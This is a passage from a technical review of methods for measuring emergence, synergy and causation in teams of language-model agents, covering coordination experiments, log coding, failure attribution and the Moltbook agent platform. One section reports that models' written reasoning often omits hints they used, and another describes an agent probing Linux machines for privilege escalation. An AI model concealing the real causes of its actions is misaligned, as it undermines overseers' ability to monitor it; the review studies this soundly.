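$\mathrm{Un}_1$ and $\mathrm{Un}_2$ are the unique information, which only $X_1$ or only $X_2$ provides. Each source's information is its unique part plus the redundancy, so $I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of the parts separately, usually the redundancy.

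### Predicting the group's future

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, call a group variable causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. Estimating a full decomposition for a large group takes far too much data, so they offer a practical criterion:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t'}) - \sum_{j} I(X^j_t; V_{t'}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group variable at time $t$, $X^j_t$ is the state of agent $j$, and $t'$ is a later time. A positive $\Psi$ is enough to establish emergence in their sense, but a negative one is inconclusive because the sum repeatedly subtracts the information that all the agents share, once for each agent.

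Suppose ten agents all know which of two plans their team is following, and each also casts a random vote. Let the group variable record the plan and whether the number of yes votes is even, and suppose both stay the same in the next round. The group variable then carries two bits about its future. Each agent knows one of those bits, the plan, but no single vote reveals whether the total is even. Subtracting one bit for each of the ten agents gives $\Psi = 2 - 10 = -8$, although one of the group variable's two bits is purely synergistic.

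*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds the overcounted information back. Its first correction restores $n-1$ copies of the information that all $n$ agents share, which in this example raises the score from −8 to the correct value of 1. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller subsets. The drawback is that the analyst must choose a definition of redundancy, which the original criterion does not require.

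Redundancy made $\Psi$ negative in some of Rosas and colleagues' simulations of a flock of ten birds. When the birds did not avoid each other, they circled a slowly moving centre whose future was easy to predict, but each bird's position also predicted that future. $\Psi$ was positive only when the birds avoided each other moderately.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to language model agents. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn whether the total was too high or too low, but they do not know the group's size or one another's guesses. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so a group usually needs agents that behave differently from one another to reach the target.

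Riedl randomly assigned groups to one of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona to each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each prompt, then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 235B, with 100 groups per prompt for each model.

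Riedl subtracted a tenth of the target from every guess to make agents comparable. The group variable was the group's error, the total minus the target. Besides the practical criterion, Riedl measured pairwise synergy, the information about both agents' next guesses that two agents' guesses provide only when taken together. A third measure was the total information that three agents' guesses provide about the group's next error. The table compares the GPT-4.1 groups with shuffled versions of their own data. A small p-value means scores tended to exceed the shuffled baseline.

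| | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, p-value | $1.5 \times 10^{-16}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' information about the next error, p-value | 0.97 | 0.85 | $3.5 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Groups with the plain prompt had synergy over time, but their members' guesses were hardly aligned with the group's next error. Personas made agents differ more consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others. Only the third prompt produced both stronger differences and alignment with the error, which Riedl interprets as goal-directed complementarity. The alignment was mostly redundant, though, since adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided almost no further information.

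The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl estimated that the third prompt improved success slightly by increasing synergy, but this effect just missed significance (p = 0.053). Of the other four language models, only Llama 3.1 70B succeeded more often with the third prompt than with personas alone. Qwen3 often reasoned in circles when told, for example, that 8 was too low and 9 too high, because no whole number lies between them. Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

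On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. An engineer who computed the criterion for one team would usually learn nothing from it. The evidence comes from pooling the groups with Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent tests. If 600 groups all had a p-value of 0.2, the combined p-value would be extremely small. Pooling also magnifies small faults in the baseline. If shuffling changes anything besides coordination, a slight shift in every group can add up to a tiny pooled p-value.

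### Synergy from shared feedback

The feedback is an obvious source of false positives. The agents never communicate, but they all receive the same word, which a program computes from all their guesses.

In a smaller game, three agents each guess high or low at random, a program announces which guess was in the majority, and all three guess the opposite in the next round. The first majority perfectly predicts the second, so the group variable carries one bit. Each agent's first guess matches the majority 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bits. The practical criterion gives $1 - 3 \times 0.19 = 0.43$, so the group passes, although no agent takes account of the others. The synergy is real, but it comes from the program that counts the guesses. If the agents keep reversing, all their guesses are identical from the second round on. Each guess then perfectly predicts the next majority, so the score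 drops to $1 - 3 = -2$, although the agents still respond to feedback in the same way.

Riedl addressed this problem by simulating agents that mechanically guess the midpoint, then removing their predicted behaviour from the real data. The practical criterion stayed positive overall, but pairwise synergy was less stable. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed only a linear time trend, synergy was significant under the plain and persona prompts (p = 0.0004 and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$) but not under the third prompt (p = 0.99). With the simulated agents as the baseline, it was significant only under the third prompt (p = 0.025, compared with 0.999 for the plain prompt and 0.90 for the persona prompt).

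Riedl considers the second baseline more relevant and attributes the 0.99 to sparse data. That is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 is weak support for the central finding after so many analyses. The mechanical agents also give the same response whenever they see the same history, whereas GPT-4.1 samples its answers. Independent randomness allowed the three agents above to pass the criterion, so a fairer baseline would use agents that respond only to feedback but vary as much as the real ones.

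### Short runs and coarse categories

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each combination of values occurs and treat the frequencies as probabilities. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that in small samples this makes entropy too low and mutual information too high, because chance patterns look like dependence. If two independent variables have $L$ levels each and there are $N$ independent observations, the estimated mutual information is too high by roughly

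$$\frac{(L-1)^2}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

With 20 observations, this bias is 0.04 bits for two levels and 0.58 bits for five, which is why Riedl coded each guess only as high or low. Interactions between three variables are even harder to estimate. According to *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), the estimated three-way term is positive in every finite sample, and its bias grows as $(L-1)^3/N$, so going from two levels to three multiplies it by eight. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found that the bias is much larger for synergy than for redundancy, so short recordings can make a system look more synergistic than it is.

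The practical criterion has the opposite bias. It subtracts ten overestimated terms from a single overestimated term, so with two levels and 20 rounds it is about 0.32 bits too low. A negative score may therefore be due only to a short run. Shuffled data of the same length have a similar bias, so Riedl subtracts the median shuffled score, which removes most of the bias. Riedl also adds half a count to every combination of values so that combinations that do not occur in the data are not given zero probability.

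Coding guesses as high or low discards detail, because a guess just above the median counts the same as one far above it. If the group's next error depended on whether agent 1's guess was moderate or extreme, high–low coding could hide this completely, and the group variable would then seem to contain information that no agent had. Riedl acknowledges that two categories might inflate synergy. Three categories lose less detail, but pairwise synergy then involves nine joint states in the current round and nine in the next, which is a lot to estimate from one short run.

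The game stops when the group succeeds, so groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Synergy could therefore appear to cause failure. For the analysis of success, Riedl used only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had finished sooner.

### What each shuffle breaks

One of Riedl's shuffles exchanges guesses between agents within each round. This keeps each round's total, and therefore the group's error, the same but removes lasting roles. For example, an agent that always guessed low no longer does so after the shuffle. A score that changes under this shuffle depends on which agent made which guess.

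The other shuffle is meant to break the alignment between agents over time, but Riedl describes it in two ways. In the main text, it shifts agents' guesses in time while preserving each agent's own dynamics. *Connecting the dots in the zona incerta* does this with neurons, shifting each neuron's recorded activity by a different random amount. In Riedl's game, this would also separate the agents' guesses from their common feedback, so the feedback alone could produce a difference from the baseline.

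The appendix describes a test that reorders blocks of rounds, using the same order for all agents. This keeps simultaneous guesses together but breaks the sequence of rounds, so a single agent that alternated between high and low guesses could produce a difference between the original and reordered data. With blocks of two rounds, about half of the pairs of consecutive rounds stay together, which makes the test conservative.

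Neither version removes coordination while keeping the agents' responses to feedback. An analyst with hundreds of independent runs could instead form scrambled groups, whose members come from different runs with the same sequence of feedback. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes a similar comparison for repeated laboratory trials.

### From prediction to causation

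Rosas and colleagues say that with observational data, "causal" in their theory means only predictive, in the economist Clive Granger's sense. They add that these predictive relationships can differ radically from the effects of interventions when some relevant variables are unobserved.

Suppose two agents read their votes for two rounds from a private file. Half of the files make them agree in both rounds, the other half make them disagree in both, and the votes are otherwise random. Agreement in the first round then perfectly predicts agreement in the second, while neither agent's vote alone predicts anything. The practical criterion gives one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no variable. But changing a first-round vote to turn agreement into disagreement would not affect the second round.

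Randomising the prompts in Riedl's experiment identifies their causal effect on the measured structure of the groups, subject to the doubts about baselines, but it doesn't show that the group variable causes anything. In this game we know that the group's error affects the next round because the program turns the error into feedback. The program also limits this effect, since a total that is 100 too high produces the same word as one that is 1 too high. And because agents see their own previous guesses, raising the total through agent 1 may have different consequences from raising it through agent 2. This makes "set the error to 10" as ambiguous as "set $S$ to 1" was with the biased coordinator.

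*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses mutual information to look for subgroups, but acknowledges that this measure alone cannot distinguish direct interaction from common input or from structure that the prompt creates. Its language model test treated token positions inside a single model as the members, rather than using a group of agents.

### The case for information decomposition

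Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers use "synergy" for too many things, including interactions between parts of a neural network, the advantage of a team over a single agent, and the gains from pairing a person with an AI. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Researchers could then falsify claims of emergence and compare them across quite different systems. Distinguishing synergy from redundancy also has practical value, because a group whose members hold redundant information can lose one and still function, while synergy may depend on every member.

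Decomposition is intended as a framework for explaining what simpler measures capture, not as a replacement for them. Some of the properties people want from a definition of redundancy are incompatible, and no definition is best for every purpose.

The disagreement affects even very simple cases. Suppose two agents vote independently at random, and a program accepts a proposal only if both vote yes. Together the votes carry 0.81 bits of information about the decision, and each alone carries 0.31. One common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy. Someone who thinks independent votes cannot be redundant would set redundancy to zero, leaving 0.19 bits of synergy. A third definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through, measures synergy as how much one could disclose about the decision without revealing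 anything about either vote, which gives 0.31 bits.

Each definition of partial information decomposition gives up a reasonable property, so better mathematics will not settle which one to use. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three properties, each an extension of a standard principle of information theory, cannot all hold, even with two sources, although any two of them can. The practical criterion is less affected because it uses only mutual information, and a positive value implies synergy under every definition that meets a few basic conditions. Estimates of the amount of synergy depend more on the choice of definition. When Riedl changed both the definition of redundancy and the bias correction, the share of GPT-4.1 groups with significant pairwise synergy fell from 32% to 20%.

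Riedl and Rosas state that a decomposition of correlations does not justify a causal conclusion, and they recommend randomising a prompt or removing a component. Their summary of the evidence counts the randomised prompts in Riedl's experiment as causal identification. The randomisation identifies the effect of the prompts, but not any effect of the group variable.

### The dispute over causal emergence

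Hoel (2016) claims in *When the map is better than the territory* that a high-level causal model can be more informative than the complete low-level one. He measures this with effective information, which involves interventions. The experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and computes the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that follows.

We can adapt one of Hoel's examples to three agents' yes-or-no votes, which have eight possible settings. Suppose a unanimous yes is permanent, while each of the other seven settings leads to one of those seven at random. The effective information is about 0.54 bits for the full eight-setting model and one bit for a high-level model with only two states, unanimous yes and everything else. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence.

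The increase comes from the weights, because the experimenter sets a unanimous yes in one case out of eight at the low level and one out of two at the high level. If the low-level experiment also set it half the time and divided the other half equally among the remaining settings, the low-level model would carry one bit too. With the same weights at both levels, a summary cannot carry more information than the full description.

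Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that maximising effective information can merge states with quite different effects. In one of their examples, it merges a state that leads to one outcome 70% of the time with another that splits almost evenly between two outcomes. Intervening on the merged state then averages over its low-level versions with equal weights, for which they see no justification. In the vote with the biased coordinator, this convention would make the effect of setting $S$ to 1 equal to 0.5, the average of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, although that value is wrong for every individual agent.

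Their second objection is that Hoel's method usually gives different models depending on whether the system is summarised before or after it is followed through time. Summarising a system and then following the summary for two steps should give the same model as following the system for two steps and then summarising it. In one three-state example, the method merges two states in one order and none in the other. An analyst of agent traces could therefore find different group variables depending on whether the log recorded every round or every other round.

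Later work has tried to fix the method by also requiring the high-level states to predict the low-level ones to a set accuracy, as *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes. But effective information also requires knowing the low-level dynamics and how to summarise them, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that this is rarely possible in observational studies. When agents exchange free text, nobody could put them in every possible state even once.

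The practical criterion uses the states that actually occur instead of Hoel's artificial weights, but when computed from ordinary logs, it measures only prediction. Neither measure tests whether different ways of producing the same group state have the same effect, as a causal abstraction requires.

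## Logs of working agent teams and public agent platforms

Riedl's agents produced only numbers, and a program recorded the group's error after every round. The log of a working team is mostly prose, commands and tool output, and the analyst usually did not control the team's instructions. Before estimating anything, the analyst has to turn the text into variables and identify the common causes that influenced it.

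### Coding text into variables

*ATLAS* automates the coding with a language model. Its test case is a single agent that tries to take control of vulnerable Linux machines. After 20 runs on a machine, the model reads the traces and proposes categories for what the agent did and what it learned. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels every step with one category of each kind. For example, it labels the command "sudo -l", which lists what a user may run with administrator rights, as a check that found exploitable privileges.

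The Alergia algorithm turns these strings of symbols into a Markov chain, a finite set of states with a probability for each move between them. It arranges the runs in a tree, where they share a branch until they differ, and merges points if what follows them looks statistically alike. On one machine, an agent that had found the exploitable privileges took control in the next step 30% of the time and kept exploring the other 70%.

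Merging assumes that histories in the same state have the same future, and 20 runs are too few to test this well. If two histories occurred ten times each, their success rates could differ by tens of percentage points and a test could still miss the difference. The language model also has access to the whole run when it labels a step, so a label like "exploitable" may reflect what happened later.

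The developers tested the learned models by having them suggest actions, one at a time, to weaker language models on the same machines. A 14-billion-parameter model took control in 23 of 60 runs with these suggestions and in one of 60 without them. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the suggestions change what the agent does. But the system also stores the stronger agent's commands, and no comparison group received those commands without the Markov chain, so we can't tell how much the learned states contributed. The paper also doesn't compare its categories with ones assigned by a person.

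Language models' labels of agent behaviour can agree poorly with people's. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label behaviours such as planning and reflection in each step, showing it only the current and earlier steps. They compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall. The person found memory use in 13 steps, while the language model found it in none. With only one human coder, it is hard to tell whose labels were wrong.

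Outcomes can be as hard to code as behaviour. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents whose success depends on the final state of a database. A language model asked to judge the runs called 99% of them failures. Another measure compared the agent's wording with its wording in successful runs. It ranked a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one 81% of the time, but only 55% of the time when a different language model played the customer. When a program can determine the outcome, as it can from a database, using one is safer than asking a language model to read the transcript.

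### How a coding error preserves a false effect

Coding errors are especially harmful when they affect a confounder. In the earlier example of the shared briefing, each agent votes yes with probability 0.9 if the briefing is persuasive, as half of them are, and 0.1 if it isn't. Suppose a language model labels the briefings and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the votes. To remove the effect of the briefing, the analyst looks only at runs labelled persuasive. Among these, the probability that agent 2 votes yes when agent 1 does is

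$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9^2 + 0.2 \times 0.1^2}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.65}{0.74} \approx 0.88.$$

When agent 1 votes no, the same calculation gives $0.09/0.26 \approx 0.35$. A yes vote from agent 1 therefore seems to raise agent 2's probability of voting yes by 0.53, when the true effect is zero. The apparent effect was 0.64 without labels, so labels that are right four times out of five remove only about a sixth of it. Most of it remains because agent 1's vote still carries information about the true briefing whenever the label might be wrong.

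| Share of briefings labelled correctly | Agent 2 votes yes if agent 1 does | Agent 2 votes yes if agent 1 votes no | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

These are the values that unlimited data would give, so more runs won't correct them. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for the errors, but estimating those rates takes a sample with trustworthy labels. If the language model's input also includes the votes when it labels the briefings, its errors may depend on the votes, and this simple calculation no longer applies.

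### Adjusting for the task and the software

Some common causes need no coding because the log names them. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 published runs from 21 benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covered 80 language models. The runs used 50 harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and supply its tools and standing instructions. A harness that asks for a plan before every command would make any model look like a planner. For each measured behaviour $y$, the researchers therefore fitted

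$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

and subtracted the estimated effects of the task and harness. The model term is necessary because otherwise a harness used mostly by one model would absorb that model's habits. They also dropped every harness that had run only one model, since nothing could separate the two.

The equation assumes that a harness shifts every model's behaviour by the same amount. If one model follows an instruction to plan and another ignores it, the adjustment attributes the difference to the models. A user may want to know that difference, but it doesn't predict what either model would do in a different harness.

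One of the resulting traits, planfulness, correlated with task success across models (0.38), but this does not justify the paper's conclusion that planfulness directly aids success. Newer models were more planful (a correlation of 0.42) and probably succeed more often for many other reasons, so release date may be a common cause of both.

The study also left out 2,162 multi-agent runs because they don't form a single sequence of steps, so its results describe models working alone. A similar adjustment for teams would need more terms, since the same model may behave differently as a reviewer than as a programmer, or with different teammates.

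### Whether written reasoning gives the real causes

Many traces include the reasoning that a model wrote before it acted. This reasoning can omit real causes of the action, so an analyst cannot rely on it alone to recover the causal graph. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. When a model used a hint to reach its answer, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) concludes from research on monitoring models' reasoning that the visible text may show only part of an agent's computation.

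The hints were in the prompt, so a complete log of the agent's context would have contained them. Comparing runs with and without a hint shows its influence even if the agent never mentions it in its reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore suggest causes to test, but an analyst shouldn't rule out a cause just because the agent didn't mention it.

Zhao and colleagues found a different gap, between models' answers to personality questionnaires and their behaviour in traces. For instance, self-reported extraversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with an energetic working style. This result concerns models' general descriptions of themselves, not their explanations of particular actions.

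### Which agent and which step caused the failure

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent and which step caused a team to fail. The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Calling a step decisive is therefore a causal claim about an intervention, but most methods base it on a single log.

Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and others published in 2025, contains 184 logs of agent teams that failed at web searches and general reasoning tasks. The 126 logs of teams assembled by an algorithm average about nine steps, and the 58 logs of Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, average about 52. Human experts read the logs and agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step, so a method's score measures agreement with their judgements about what a correction would have done. Naagarajan and Streif give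 the original accuracies for identifying the decisive step as 25.5% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones.

Several methods from 2026 first build a graph. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) introduces CHIEF, which uses a language model to divide the log into subtasks and extract what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. The model then draws edges between subtasks, agents and steps. Next it writes criteria that each subtask should have met, works backwards through the subtasks that failed, and decides whether each error began there or came from an earlier step. It does not count errors that the team later corrected.

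CHIEF never reruns the team, although its last stage is called counterfactual attribution. Some edges in its graph record data passed from one step to another, which an analyst could verify in the log. The others are the language model's inferences, and the CHIEF paper lists hallucinated edges as a limitation. In a test on the long logs, adding the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered agent accuracy from 50% to 38%. A graph can also help by organising a long text for the language model that reads it, whether or not its edges are causal.

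*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for an edge. The earlier step must be both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The paper writes these conditions in the $do$ notation for interventions, but tests them by asking a language model what would happen. A language model also writes corrections and predicts the final answer after the first $i$ steps have been corrected. A step gets credit for how much closer its correction brings the predicted answer to the right one. The paper accurately describes its method as "causal-inspired".

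In one of its examples, a team has to find the missing character in a program. A web-browsing agent returns incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passes them on at step 9, and an assistant makes up a solution at step 12. DCFA attributes the failure to step 12, as the experts do. But when it evaluates a correction to step 8, it leaves all the later messages unchanged. A real team would have replied differently to complete definitions, and the assistant might not have needed to make up a solution.

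The table gives the percentage of logs for which each method found the decisive step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the best result on the short logs. FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for statistical patterns across the runs. The last row is a simple ranking by Cha and colleagues that uses features such as a step's position, length and signs of error, without a language model.

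| Method | Knows the correct answer to the task | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | No | 45.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF | Yes | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 53.2 | 22.4 |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | Yes | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Opus 5 | No | 55.2 | 29.3 |
| FAMAS | Yes | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| Ranking by simple features | No | 36.5 | 24.1 |

On the long logs, 29.3% is only 17 of 58, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. The simple ranking also does strikingly well. Cha and colleagues trained it on other logs from the same benchmark, so it could learn where experts tend to place the error. In *StepFinder* (2026), conventional sequence models likewise generally beat methods that prompt a language model. Agreement with the experts may therefore reflect patterns in their labels as well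 as an understanding of causes.

Naagarajan and Streif show how large this problem can be. In their tests, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of their agents failed by giving up, and the labelling convention places such failures near the end of the run. They propose reporting how far a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the run's content. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly outperformed it on other data.

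A failure may have no single decisive step. Suppose a researcher agent finds the wrong date, and a writer agent would have misread the right one. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the answer wrong, so neither step is decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects several expert views of each failure, with the reasons for them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) keeps a single label but also reports how often a prediction falls within a few steps of it. Who&When Pro, a larger version of the original benchmark, includes 1,750 text-only logs of agent teams. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used only these logs because attribution for single agents is nearly solved on that benchmark.

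### Changing a step and running the team again

Replay methods test whether a step caused a failure by changing that step and running the rest of the task again. DoVer (Ma et al., 2025), a debugging system, checks hypotheses about what went wrong in this way. If correcting the reviewer's message reliably leads to success, that is direct evidence that the message mattered, and it doesn't depend on a graph inferred from text.

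FAMAS also reruns the team, but it doesn't correct any step, so it finds only associations between actions and failure. It still had the best score on the long logs, where it used about 432,000 tokens per log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

Reruns diverge even if researchers change nothing. Agents sample their words, so one different phrase near the start can change what the team does later. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but it also changes the agents being studied. The web pages and models the run used may also have changed, and an earlier run may have altered a database.

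A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure. Suppose the team succeeds in 30% of reruns whether or not anyone corrects a step. If a debugger tries one correction at each of ten steps, with one rerun each, the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. To avoid blaming a harmless step, the debugger should also rerun the team from the same point without the correction and compare success rates over many reruns. Testing one correction at each of 52 steps, with 100 reruns each, takes 5,200 reruns, plus the uncorrected reruns needed for comparison.

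Cha and colleagues try to reduce the number of replays needed by predicting which events a replay would find important. With five guesses per trace, their predictor found 93% of the most important events in kinds of trace it was not trained on. However, they assume that replay is deterministic, and most of their traces are adapted from question-answering and similar datasets rather than logs of working teams. The predictor is most useful for choosing which events to test when only a few replays are possible.

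Researchers can sometimes test whether a step caused a failure without running the language model again. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first change an agent made to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. In the others, the goal was still within reach when the agent stopped. Those failures therefore have no causal step of this kind, although a human reader could easily pick a step to blame.

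### What it means to change an action made of text

A rerun shows what tends to happen after a change. A person investigating a particular failure may instead want to know what the change would have done in that run, with the same random noise. Working this out in a structural causal model means inferring the noise from what actually happened, then making the change while keeping that noise fixed.

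Earlier work generated counterfactual text from language models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The next token can be sampled by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest total. A token that was selected probably had high noise, which makes it more likely to appear in the counterfactual text too.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In a text game, an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. To predict what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, the token method makes "2" more likely. But in the lion scene, option 2 means facing the animal, so the method predicts boldness from an agent that has just been cautious.

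Their method first summarises the observed action by its meaning, here cautious or bold, and infers what that implies for the new scene. It then converts the summary back into an action. If $a'$ is a possible action, $s'$ the new scene and $y'$ the inferred meaning, then

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

Suppose in the lion scene the agent would normally face the animal 50% of the time, back away 30% and climb a tree 20%. If the inferred meaning is certain to be "cautious", the formula removes facing the animal and raises backing away to 60% and climbing to 40%. In practice, the method infers a probability distribution over meanings. It needs only samples of the model's output, so it can work with a hosted model.

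Pona and colleagues tested the idea by changing a model so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. Ideally, the person's profession would stay the same. With token counterfactuals, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for the new method. The experiments used small, older models such as GPT-2 XL, and none involved a team. The new method also conditions on the profession that the test then measures, so a low rate of change is close to what it was designed to produce. Nobody can observe the true counterfactual to check the method's output against it.

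The choice of summary also affects the answer. If the analyst had summarised hiding from the bear as "stays put" instead of "cautious", the method might have predicted that the agent would stand and face the lion. Failure attribution has the same ambiguity, because "correct the reviewer's message" could mean a polite warning, a blunt rejection or a complete solution, and the team may respond differently to each. A replay tests only one of these texts, so a claim about corrections in general requires replaying a sample of them.

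### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook is a discussion site for language model agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, the agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. One high-level model is that agents adopt ideas from one another's posts. Another is that human owners saw which themes were getting attention and told their agents to post more about them. Both models explain why a theme spreads, but they predict different effects of an intervention. Hiding the posts from other agents should stop the spread under the first model but not under the second.

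In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous activity from human influence using the times of posts. The agents' software wakes them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean, and treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. The data cover 14 days, 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

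The ratio is an uncertain measure of autonomy. An agent may wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with a fixed probability $p$ each time it wakes, the ratio is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so a completely autonomous agent falls below 0.5 only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Long gaps can distort the ratio even more. A security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours during the study, and an agent with 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours has a ratio of about 1.5. The classification is therefore reliable only if it excludes the shutdown.

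A regular posting schedule doesn't show that an agent chose its own topics. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the configuration files that specify agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to promote a religion every four hours, and the timing of its posts would look autonomous.

Li used the shutdown as a natural experiment, since owners had to reconnect every agent by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the posts. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the overall share differs from the 54.8% above, and Li reports elsewhere in the paper that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the burst of activity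 after it.

Two further checks gave no support, since promotional language and the characteristics of owners' accounts were unrelated to timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals capture different kinds of human influence, but it is equally possible that some of them don't measure human influence at all.

The paper mainly claims that people drove most of the viral behaviour. None of the six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design and one was mixed. But only 15.3% of classified accounts looked autonomous, so the probability that six randomly chosen accounts would include no autonomous-looking ones is $0.847^6 \approx 0.37$. The timing data alone are therefore weak evidence about where these phenomena came from.

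Other evidence for human involvement is more direct. Li cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that people could post as any agent. Another investigator traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site. Li also found that four accounts, coordinated to within a second, had written 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. An analyst who treated each comment as a sign of collective interest would have mistaken these accounts' output for collective behaviour.

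Agents may still influence each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that early hostile posts in a thread increase conflict in the replies. This is plausible because agents normally read a thread before replying. But a provocative topic could produce both the early hostility and the later conflict, and similar agents may choose the same threads (homophily). *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (June 2026) still described Moltbook as a network where agents interact without human intervention.

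Shared instructions are a third possible explanation for collective behaviour, besides mutual influence and individual prompting. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that when a platform changed its instructions to agents, posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvotes changed too, in some cases overnight. Agents responded strongly to strict limits but mostly ignored gentle advice. Other features, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, stayed the same, and the paper attributes these to the underlying language models. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other events on the same day, but a new instruction explains an abrupt change across the whole site more easily than gradual persuasion among agents does.

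## Experiments that intervene on LLM agents

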